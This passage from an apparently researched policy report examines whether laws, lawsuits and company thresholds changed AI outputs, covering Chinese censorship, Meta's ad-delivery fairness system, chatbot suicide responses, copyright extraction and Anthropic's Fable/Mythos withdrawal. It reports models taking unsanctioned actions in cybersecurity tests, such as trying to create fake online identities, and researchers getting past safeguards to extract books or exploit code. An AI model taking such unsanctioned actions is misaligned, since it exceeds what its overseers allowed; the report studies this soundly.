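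When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the models refused outright less often but more often evaded the question, sending users to official channels or giving heavily qualified answers in 23% of cases, compared with 2% in English. An auditor who counted only refusals would therefore miss much of the restriction in the language most Chinese users speak.

### Separating the law from training data and company choice

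The American models' gap of 23 points suggests that Chinese law doesn't explain the whole difference, since their developers don't need the CAC's approval. Training data may explain part of it. Decades of censorship have removed material about protests from the Chinese web, so a model could learn less about them even if the Interim Measures didn't apply to its developer. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, gave answers more favourable to Beijing when researchers questioned them in Chinese instead of English.

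But missing data can't be the only cause. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1's answers with the reasoning it writes before them. The reasoning often contained sensitive terms that the answers left out, so the model had evidently learned those terms.

Some restrictions are also applied outside the model. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), filters on DeepSeek's servers interrupt or overwrite answers in its app on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports error messages from Alibaba's Qwen3 Max, which suggests that a filter stopped the sensitive questions before they reached the model. The downloadable version of R1 lacks the app's filters but still has restrictions from its training. Other groups have retrained it to answer more of the suppressed questions.

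Companies subject to the same law also behave differently. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that Wenxiaoyan, a popular Chinese chatbot, was not clearly more likely to refuse questions about Chinese political figures than about foreign ones. *R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3 on 10,030 prompts that R1, a later model from the same company, tended to censor. V3 censored about 13% of them. This comparison exaggerates the difference between the models because the team chose the prompts based on R1's responses. Still, the law seems to leave developers considerable room to decide how much to block.

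The best evidence that the law had an effect would come from comparing the same model before and after the rules, or versions that one company sells inside and outside China. Pan and Xu's weaker evidence is that ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the lowest refusal rate, was the only one of the four released before the Interim Measures took effect. But ChatGLM also originated at a university, which may have made its developers less inclined to censor, and Pan and Xu make no causal claim.

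The CAC's account of its campaign between April and July 2025 is more direct evidence. It reported that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies, including 360, had improved the software they use to block political content. The regulator has an interest in describing its campaign as a success, but the reported changes to data and filters match what outsiders measure. The law has probably changed outputs, though nobody has isolated by how much. Part of that change may have come through the training data, which the standard requires developers to filter.

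A model that refuses to discuss a forbidden subject is a success by the CAC's standards, but the refusal harms a student who wants to know who Liu Xiaobo was. The restrictions can also affect people with no interest in politics. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby inscriptions praising Mao Zedong.

### Meta's housing advertisements

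In the Chinese case, researchers have to compare models that differ in many ways. With Meta's advertising system, they could run the same advertisement with and without the software that a legal settlement required.

In *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc*, the Justice Department alleged in June 2022 that Meta's algorithms relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex when choosing which Facebook users would see housing advertisements. An advertiser can ask for a balanced audience and still reach mostly one group, because Meta's software shows each advertisement to the people it predicts will respond. Under the settlement, Meta stopped using an audience-selection tool called Special Ad Audience and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System. It also paid $115,054, which ProPublica reports was the legal maximum.

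Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe how the system works. It starts with the users who fit the advertiser's criteria and calculates each group's share of all the advertisements those users saw in the past 30 days. It then compares these shares with the groups' shares of the showings, or impressions, of the housing advertisement. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

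variance = ½ × sum over groups of |share of all impressions − share of this advertisement's impressions|

Suppose men account for 45% of all impressions and women for 55%, but an advertisement for a flat in Chicago gets 30% of its impressions from men and 70% from women. The variance is ½ × (15 + 15) = 15%, so 15 of every 100 impressions would have to move from women to men. The system tries to close such gaps by raising or lowering the advertisement's bids in the automatic auctions that determine what each user sees. Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes, and the software that adjusts the bids doesn't receive any individual's race or sex.

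In January 2023, Meta and the department agreed on the share of housing advertisements that must stay within each limit.

| Limit on variance | Advertisements with at least 300 impressions | Advertisements with at least 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

The outside consultancy Guidehouse checks compliance every four months. Its second report verified that Meta had met the targets, according to Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023). But Meta proposed Guidehouse, subject to the department's consent, and pays it. Guidehouse also works from totals that Meta supplies, so it can catch arithmetic mistakes but is unlikely to discover that the totals themselves are wrong.

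Imana and colleagues tested Meta's system without relying on the company's figures. They bought 36 pairs of advertisements for things like golf, university courses and a hair product, and declared one ad in each pair to be about housing, which switched the system on. They measured variance by race in half of the pairs and by sex in the other half. Without the system, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 tests. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance by sex left less room for improvement, since it was already below 5% in 15 of 18 tests without the system.

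These figures make the system look somewhat better than it is. Outsiders can't see Meta's baseline, so the team estimated it from the average audience of the advertisements with the system on, which places those advertisements close to the baseline. The raw audiences, which don't depend on this estimate, also changed. Black users received 60% to 65% of the hair product's impressions without the system and 43% to 44% with it.

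With Meta's system on, advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.0%. For the hair product, both groups saw the advertisement less in four of six comparisons. This loss was avoidable, because the team reached more people in every group, at a lower cost than Meta's system did, by splitting the budget between groups.

The targets also have gaps. They count impressions rather than people, so showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would satisfy them perfectly. They also count every advertisement equally, although a few large campaigns account for most impressions. Using data on political advertisements, Imana and colleagues calculated that Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving out 79% of all impressions by exempting only the largest campaigns, though they don't show that Meta has done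 this.

When it announced the targets, the Justice Department said that court oversight would run until 27 June 2026. Unless the court extended it, any use of the system by Meta since then has been voluntary.

### Chatbots and users at risk of suicide

California's SB 243 followed several lawsuits over the deaths of young chatbot users. Since January 2026, it has required operators of companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services and to publish their procedure for such conversations. People injured by a violation can sue.

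In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 general chatbots in September 2026. The simulated user mentioned suicidal thoughts, refused up to ten referrals to outside help, and then changed the subject. The chatbots made a referral in every conversation, and in 99.7% of conversations they did so in the first reply.

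Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 of the ten refusals. The team tested two successive versions of each of five chatbots, and the newer version stopped sooner in every case.

A chatbot that stops repeating a referral sooner doesn't necessarily give worse care. The Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply after a refusal. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating it, but asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies once the user had changed the subject. Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help, only 2% asked what was stopping them. Nepal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established how persistent a chatbot should be.

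The chatbots were nearly uniform on the one output that SB 243 specifies, but varied widely in what came next. The law may not have caused the uniformity, because the team tested general models through a programming interface, without the extra instructions and filters that companies add to consumer products, and developers may have trained their models to give crisis numbers long before January.

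Companion apps did much worse than general chatbots in longer conversations. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, held 960 conversations of 20 turns each with public products, using simulated users who were considering or planning suicide. A language model counted harmful behaviours, such as agreeing that the situation was hopeless or discouraging contact with other people. Character.AI and Replika averaged 15.1 per conversation, compared with 5.0 for four general chatbots.

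Product type doesn't fully explain the results, since Grok 4.3, a general chatbot, averaged 12.0, while GPT-5.5 averaged 2.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.4. GPT-5.4 did the counting and comes from the same company as GPT-5.5, so small differences in the ranking deserve little weight, but the gap between 1.4 and 15.1 is too large to dismiss for that reason. The gap suggests that a companion app could display a crisis number, as California requires, and still do harm in the rest of the conversation. However, the simulated users were Singaporean, so the results don't show how the apps treat Californians.

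Neither study tested the same products before January 2026, so neither measures the effect of SB 243. Earlier work doesn't provide that baseline. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, July 2025), 43 clinicians and trainees rated the replies of OLMo-2-32b, an open model. It became less likely to invite the user to keep talking as signs of risk accumulated, but both the model and the test differed from those in the two later studies.

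### Labels on AI-generated content

China also has a mandatory standard for labelling AI-generated content, which took effect on 1 September 2025. Tech Jacks Solutions says it specifies both visible labels and hidden information in the file. The EU's transparency rules for such content followed in August 2026.

Compliance with a labelling duty can mean either of two rates: the share of images that have a label when a service generates them, or the share that still have one after people have cropped, copied and reposted them. An inspector could measure the first by generating 1,000 images and counting the labels, but the second matters more to viewers. In a hypothetical case where 950 of the 1,000 images started with hidden labels and half of those lost them when users shared the files, the service's compliance rate would be 95%, but only 47.5% of the images in circulation would be labelled.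 The dates on which the duties began are not evidence about either rate.

### What the successful output rules share

For both Meta's housing advertisements and China's refusal rules, the authorities defined an output and set a numerical standard for it, and someone other than the developer checked at least part of the result. The companies also had a strong reason to pass, other than a large fine. Meta's payment was trivial for a company of its size, but defying a court order would have been serious, and a Chinese developer that fails the regulator's tests can't launch its service.

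The same system failed to bring the variance within the 10% limit when Meta voluntarily extended it to advertisements for jobs and credit, where the settlement's targets didn't apply. When Imana and colleagues reran their hair-product advertisement and declared it to be about employment or credit, Black users received 55% to 60% of the impressions. That is much closer to the 60% to 65% without the system than to the 43% to 44% for housing.

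The company and the advertisement were the same, and so was the system, according to Meta. Because the agreed target, the outside reviewer and the court were all missing, the experiment can't show which of them mattered most. It also used only one advertisement, shown to three audiences for each category. But earlier evidence is consistent with the result. After Meta settled with the National Fair Housing Alliance in 2019, outside researchers still found demographic bias in its tools for selecting audiences, including Special Ad Audience, which the 2022 settlement later stopped it from using for housing.

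New York City's hiring-audit law defines a measurement but sets no limit on the result, and researchers couldn't establish that it had made any tool less biased. SB 243 also sets no pass mark, yet in the chatbot audits 17 models gave crisis referrals almost without exception. Developers may supply an output without much pressure when it is inexpensive and drives away few users. Meta's system, by contrast, made advertising less efficient.

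The court's oversight was due to end, and if the pattern is right, housing advertisements could then drift back towards their old audiences. Outsiders can check for this without Meta's permission. Each advertisement in the paired tests had a budget of $20, so all 36 pairs cost at most $1,440.

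## Copyright rulings and deletion orders

The settlement over Meta's housing advertisements set a numerical limit on an output, which copyright courts rarely do. They decide whether a company copied a work unlawfully, and the usual remedy is money, so a developer can lose a case, pay, and keep selling the same model.

Most of the cases are also unfinished. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) counts eight new AI copyright lawsuits that month. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that American courts have not settled whether companies may train on copyrighted work.

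### Bartz v. Anthropic

The largest payment so far came from a suit by book authors against Anthropic, which the developer had partly won. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup held that AI companies may train on books they have bought legally, but not on illegal copies, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). Training on the bought books was fair use, an American exception to copyright that depends on the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market.

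Anthropic had also downloaded millions of books from pirate websites and kept them as a permanent library, including some it had decided not to train on. Alsup refused to rule for Anthropic on these copies and sent the claim to trial, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb.

Anthropic settled before trial for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books. It also agreed to destroy the pirated files and any copies of them (Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge’s Approval* (2025)). That duty doesn't require Anthropic to delete or retrain a model, and there is no sign that the company retrained one because of the case.

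A second judge gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calculates a payment of $3,127 for each claimed book after fees and expenses, which authors and publishers usually split equally. Two appeals over lawyers' fees and one from a dissatisfied author followed in August.

The settlement gives other developers a strong reason to change where they get books. Buying 482,460 books at $20 each would cost $9.6 million, less than 1% of what Anthropic agreed to pay. But Anthropic had started buying and scanning printed books in 2024, months before the authors sued. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in a separate case brought by authors, states that the company used the pirate site Library Genesis for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 but not for later models. Fear of lawsuits may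 have influenced both companies, but neither changed its practice in response to a judgment. Buying books instead of pirating them also doesn't change the text a model learns from.

### Training on a work and reproducing it

Alsup's ruling concerned conduct before anyone used the model. Another judge ruled for Meta in a similar case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, the same week. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, point out that the plaintiffs in both cases had not shown that the models could output substantial parts of their books. The rulings therefore give little guidance on cases where a chatbot reproduces a chapter.

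Developers argue that training is "transformative", meaning that it uses a work for a new purpose. For example, they extract patterns of language from a novel that was written for people to read. This argument is much weaker when the model reproduces paragraphs from the novel, because users can then read the copy instead of the book.

The dispute between The New York Times and OpenAI covers both acts. The Times sued in December 2023, and in September 2026 both sides asked for judgment without a trial. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the judge had not ruled by 2 November. Rijo also describes a brief in which the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supports neither side, argues that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't.

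The US government supports OpenAI on training. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the government's brief asks the court to consider training in isolation, whereas an earlier US Copyright Office report also gave weight to the source of the data, the safeguards on outputs and the availability of licences. If a court considers training in isolation, a developer can lose only over outputs, which it can change without changing the model.

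Music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics, and the judge has had trouble separating the issues. At a hearing on fair use, she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about which outputs were in dispute (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*).

One American court has rejected fair use for AI training, in a case about a legal research tool rather than a chatbot. The tool's developer had used material from Westlaw, a competing service. The appeal was still pending in mid-2026, according to Law360's *6 Copyright Cases To Watch In The Second Half Of 2026* (2026).

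### Whether a model is itself a copy

Courts in Munich and London, ruling a week apart, reached opposite conclusions on whether an AI model itself contains copies of the works it was trained on.

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, brought the Munich case over the lyrics of nine songs that ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple requests. On 11 November 2025, the court held that both storing the lyrics in the model's parameters and reproducing them in answers infringed copyright (CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI*). The legal news site Mondaq reports that the model often assigned the memorised words probabilities close to 100%. The court also refused to apply the EU's exception for text and data mining, because lyrics that remain in a finished model no longer serve that purpose.

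GEMA won damages, information about the use of the lyrics and an injunction against further infringement. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* says the court recognised that it is hard to remove training data from a model, but still made OpenAI responsible for preventing further infringements. The law firm suggests that a developer could comply by using output filters, internal guidelines or licences, or by retraining for future versions. A filter would keep the lyrics from users but leave them in the parameters, where the court had also found an infringement. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and the appeal seems not to have been decided yet.

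In London, Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK (Tobitt, 2025). On 4 November 2025, the High Court rejected the claim that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy", because the model doesn't store the photographs.

Getty did get one change to Stable Diffusion. Stability blocked the prompts that produced the particular images Getty had complained about, and Getty then dropped that claim. The judge also found some trade mark infringement, which the lawyers Popple and Acton (2026) describe as limited and historic. Getty has permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", and Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* lists the appeal as pending.

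### How much protected text models reproduce

The American lawsuits have produced unusually large measurements of ChatGPT's output to users. The court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations, and experts for both sides searched them for copied text. The figures below come from OpenAI's brief in the authors' case and its memorandum of the same date and title in the news cases. They are therefore the defendant's account, even where they describe what the plaintiffs' experts found.

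| Who searched | Works | Conversations | Copied passages found | Per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | 212 books | 20 million | 14 | 0.7 |
| Authors' side | The same books | 108 million | 31 | 0.3 |
| OpenAI's expert | News articles | 20 million | 24 | 1.2 |

The passages were mostly short. Of the 14 from books, 12 had 32 words or fewer, and the longest had 122. The rates are tiny, but ChatGPT is so widely used that the total could still be large. At 1.2 per million, a billion conversations would contain 1,200 passages copied from these publishers' articles alone.

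The news publishers dispute the sample. The New York Times' *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs’ Motion for Sanctions* (2026) alleges that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations and replaced more than 1.7 million of the 20 million the plaintiffs had selected. The publishers say the sample therefore has too few conversations in which ChatGPT fetched web pages, where copying from news sites would be easiest to find. They asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample.

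Conversation records show what ordinary users receive, which may be much less than the model could produce. To test how much models could produce, Ahmed and colleagues tried to recover whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words.

| Model | Share of the first Harry Potter book recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
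| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

The team had to get around safeguards in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, but not in the other two. The settings differed between models, so the table isn't a ranking. Harry Potter is also an extreme case. The team mostly chose books that an earlier study had found to be heavily memorised, yet most attempts recovered 10% of the book or less. These models are now more than a year old, and *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, a legal analysis, reports that memorisation varies significantly between model families, versions, sizes and individual works.

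The two kinds of evidence are compatible, because a model could contain a book's text even if users rarely ask for it. OpenAI's low rates support its argument that ChatGPT doesn't replace the books, while the recovered chapters support the Munich court's view that a model can contain a copy.

### Filters and the effect of lawsuits

OpenAI's brief describes four measures against copying. The company removes repeated passages from the training data, because a model is more likely to memorise text that appears many times. It also adjusts the training method to discourage memorisation, trains the finished model to refuse requests for protected text, and filters the outputs.

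The output filter uses a Bloom filter, a compact index of passages that OpenAI found in testing the model was likely to repeat. Software checks the model's output against this index as the model writes. It catches every exact match with a listed passage but can't catch passages that weren't added to the index, and it sometimes flags unlisted text by mistake.

A filter is much cheaper than retraining. A court order about nine songs would add a few thousand words to the filter's index, whereas retraining means paying for the whole training run again. The company can also add a filter within days and keep the abilities that customers pay for. However, the text stays in the model. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) found that further training could greatly increase the amount of a book that researchers recovered from a model. Unlearning methods, which try to remove knowledge without full retraining,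 have mostly failed to remove it for good.

It is harder to show that lawsuits made copying rarer. OpenAI says it began removing repeated passages by 2019, years before anyone sued over ChatGPT, and improved its refusal training in 2023 and 2024, while the lawsuits were under way. A better test would compare conversations from before and after OpenAI introduced the output filter. In March 2026, the court ordered the company to hand over 88 million conversations from before then (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026)).

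The authors' sample of 108 million equals the first 20 million conversations plus these 88 million, so it may combine them. If it does, and the filter had greatly reduced copying, the larger sample should have the higher rate, but its rate is lower. This is weak evidence that the filter did little, because the two sides may have counted differently and some of the first 20 million conversations may predate the filter.

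The music publishers' lawsuit against Anthropic has had the clearest effect of any lawsuit on a chatbot's safeguards. In January 2025, Anthropic agreed to keep its existing safeguards against reproducing lyrics and to apply them to new models, but the agreement doesn't cover other kinds of text.

### What licences change

Rights holders often use lawsuits to obtain licences. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argues in a brief supporting the authors that a robust market for AI training licences already exists. OpenAI signed such a licence with News Corp, the publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*, in 2024.

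Under a news licence, the developer pays the publisher and may get articles from behind a paywall. The licence can also change what users see, for example by adding attributed quotations and links to answers about current events. It probably has little effect on the model's general abilities, since the data compliance gap was small when researchers left out news publishers entirely. Nobody seems to have published a test comparing the same chatbot before and after a licence.

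Music licences have changed products more visibly. When the music generator Udio settled with Universal Music in October 2025, it stopped letting users download the songs they made, and the two companies planned a new licensed service. A month later, Udio's competitor Suno agreed with Warner Music to replace its models with licensed ones.

Neither deal is evidence that the songs became less imitative. Suno still faces nine music copyright cases in three American courts, according to the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI's *Creative & media*. In November 2026, another 16 musicians joined a separate class action against Suno that includes examples from its newer v6 model. That suit is about the musicians' rights over their identities and biometric data, which a record company's copyright licence may not cover.

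### Payment and consent as the aim

Rights holders can object that changed behaviour is the wrong test of a copyright ruling, because their aim may be payment. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that GEMA has said it wants licence fees for training, for reproduction in outputs and for users' later use of those outputs. If OpenAI paid all three, GEMA would have succeeded even if ChatGPT kept quoting the lyrics.

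By that standard, the Anthropic settlement did well. Rights holders claimed 91% of the eligible books, whereas participation in class actions is often below 10%. The publisher Bloomsbury expected about $21 million as its half of the payments on 14,087 titles. But many authors whose publishers had not registered their copyrights got nothing.

The settlement did less to address consent. It paid authors years after Anthropic had copied their books, and an author who would have refused at any price could only opt out and sue separately, as about 100 authors and publishers have done. An output filter doesn't help an author who objects to the training itself. Someone who wants a work completely removed from a model needs the model to be deleted.

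### Models that regulators ordered companies to delete

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has obtained deletion orders against several companies, though for misuse of personal data rather than copyright infringement. It reasons that a company shouldn't keep benefiting from data it obtained unlawfully. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* traces the idea to a 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data.

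The best-documented case is Everalbum, a photo-storage app that used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. Its 2021 settlement with the FTC required it to delete, within 90 days, any model or algorithm developed even partly with unlawfully collected data. The company, by then called Paravision, reported in January 2022 that it had done so. The law firm Mintz (2024) concludes that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms, but the evidence in this case is the company's own report to the regulator, not an inspection. The remedy does not stop a company from training a replacement on lawfully obtained photographs.

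Mintz lists three later settlements with similar terms.

| Company | System or service | Year of settlement |
|---|---|---|
| WW and Kurbo | Weight-loss app used by children | 2022 |
| Edmodo | Online service for schools | 2023 |
| Rite Aid | Face recognition in pharmacies | 2023 |

None of these orders concerned a frontier language model, and no order against one appears to have followed, partly for practical reasons. Everalbum's models depended on its own customers' photographs, so the unlawful data were easy to identify and deletion harmed few people outside the company. A frontier model learns from trillions of tokens from many sources, and deleting it because a small share of them were unlawful would take a product away from millions of users. The Times asked for the destruction of OpenAI's models in its original complaint, but no court has ordered it.

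The FTC has also become less keen on deletion orders. Commissioner Mark Meador said that they "are viewed as the more extreme measures" and that a remedy has to solve the problem, though he didn't rule them out (Law360). A review on Mondaq of the FTC's 2025 enforcement finds that the agency has become less interested in personal data used for training.

### Clearview AI and the European fines

In 2022, regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined the face-recognition company Clearview AI €20 million and ordered it to delete data on their countries' residents. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview hadn't shown that it was complying, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The UK's £7.5 million fine has been in dispute since 2022 over whether British law applies to the company.

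Clearview appears to have paid none of the EU fines. In October 2025, the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria and said the company was still ignoring European regulators. Clearview maintains that EU law doesn't apply to it. Because it has no office in the EU, the authorities have little they can seize, even if the company could afford to pay.

American privacy law limited who could use Clearview's face database. In 2022, the company settled a suit under Illinois's biometrics law by agreeing not to sell most private companies access to it anywhere in the United States. Clearview kept the database and continued to sell searches to police.

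## Case histories of thresholds and tests that altered a release

Court and regulatory decisions about training data have mostly left finished language models on sale. Developers have sometimes delayed or restricted their own models because of what the models could do. The leading companies have written policies for this that set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must add safeguards or hold the model back. In June 2026 the US government also forced two models off the market, without any published threshold.

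### Claude Opus 4 and an inconclusive test

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than it had given any earlier model, although it hadn't established that the model needed them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the stronger protections apply to any model that reaches the threshold, and to any that the company can't yet place far enough below it. Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold, but its tests of Opus 4 didn't establish whether the new model was too.

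A rule like Anthropic's can work even with a poor test, because an unclear result is enough to trigger it. Biology scores are a weak guide to what a beginner can do in a laboratory, so a company that waited for proof of danger before acting could wait a long time.

Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI programs that read requests and answers as they pass and block a narrow class of weapons material. It aimed them at long chains of instructions rather than single facts that anyone can look up. It also adopted more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's parameters, including a limit on how fast data can leave its servers. If the parameters filled one terabyte and the limit were 10 megabytes a second (both figures are invented), a thief would need about 28 hours to copy them, which gives the security staff time to notice.

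The release changed what users could get out of Opus 4 and made the model harder to steal, but the classifiers didn't remove any knowledge from it. Anthropic could also drop the protections if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

No American law required Anthropic to add these safeguards, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models didn't begin until August 2025. Commercial interest may explain part of the security work, since the parameters are among the company's most valuable property. It explains the classifiers less well, because they use extra computation and sometimes block legitimate questions. The written policy is the most likely cause, but the evidence is Anthropic's own account, and a company cautious enough to write such a policy might have added the safeguards without one.

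### One model, two releases

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released a single underlying model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive cybersecurity. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers that blocked hacking requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set these classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. In the month before the launch, it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards.

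Users complained that Anthropic's safeguards were too broad, and the company had to keep customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around them. These drawbacks make a purely commercial explanation for its choices unlikely, although releasing a hacking model without safeguards would also have been a commercial risk.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government, the UK's AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before launch, and that none found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. The statement names no safeguard that the company changed because of the government testing, so it is unclear whether that testing altered the product.

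Government testers have also found problems they weren't primarily looking for. AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that most of these actions involved Mythos 5. A tester who checked only whether the models could complete the hacking tasks would have missed this behaviour.

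### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

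| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | A presidential executive order calls for voluntary sharing of advanced models with the government before release |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes the licence requirement, and Anthropic disables both models worldwide |
| 23 June | An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sues to overturn the order |
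| 26 June | The department allows approved organisations to use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in his letter that officials feared military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could use the models, according to Reuters.

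Anthropic replied that the method exposed no unusual abilities. In its tests, less capable models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If that is right, withdrawing Fable did not keep these abilities from anyone. The better argument for the order is that someone might later have broken Fable's safeguards completely. Fable and Mythos were the same underlying model, so that person would have had Mythos's hacking abilities, and outsiders had found a partial way past the safeguards within days.

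A representative asked Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, about reports that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Kessler told Congress that the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). The department didn't put the order through the interagency review it uses for licence applications. Anthropic has published its side of the technical argument in some detail, but the government has published little, so outsiders can't judge the dispute fairly.

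### Whether using a model is an export

The order's legal basis was new. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

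Both grounds depend on treating access to a model as an export. American law counts the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But a Fable user receives only answers, not the model's parameters or source code. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department itself treated remote use of software as outside export control. Congress was also considering a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the existing law didn't cover it.

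The government could answer that access lets a foreign rival copy a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares distillation with reverse engineering, which means recovering source code from a finished program. The deemed-export rules exclude finished programs even though they can be reverse-engineered. The essay concludes that the order's legal backing was "novel and uncertain". The controls ended a week after the customer sued, so it seems that no court tested the theory.

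### What changed after the order

Users lost access to Fable for almost three weeks. Before it returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time and sends the blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards. This is the best-documented case in which a reported weakness, government pressure and government testing changed a model's outputs.

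It is less clear how much the change improved safety. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that the old safeguards were already extremely strong, and the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. No independent test shows how much harder the change made a real attack.

The order may have had a larger effect on other companies. The executive order of 2 June lets developers give the government a model up to 30 days before release but doesn't require it. Kessler told Congress, however, that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't do so. On 26 June another developer announced that it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had given the government, at the government's request. Mayer Brown doesn't name the developer, but it was probably OpenAI, since *Commerce Department greenlights limited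 return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reported the next day that OpenAI had called government reviews of its model unsustainable.

State control over access took effect quickly here, but a company can't prepare for a threshold that nobody has published. Lutnick reserved the right to change the restrictions and the list of approved users. Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the department was making policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a clear and transparent process.

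### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

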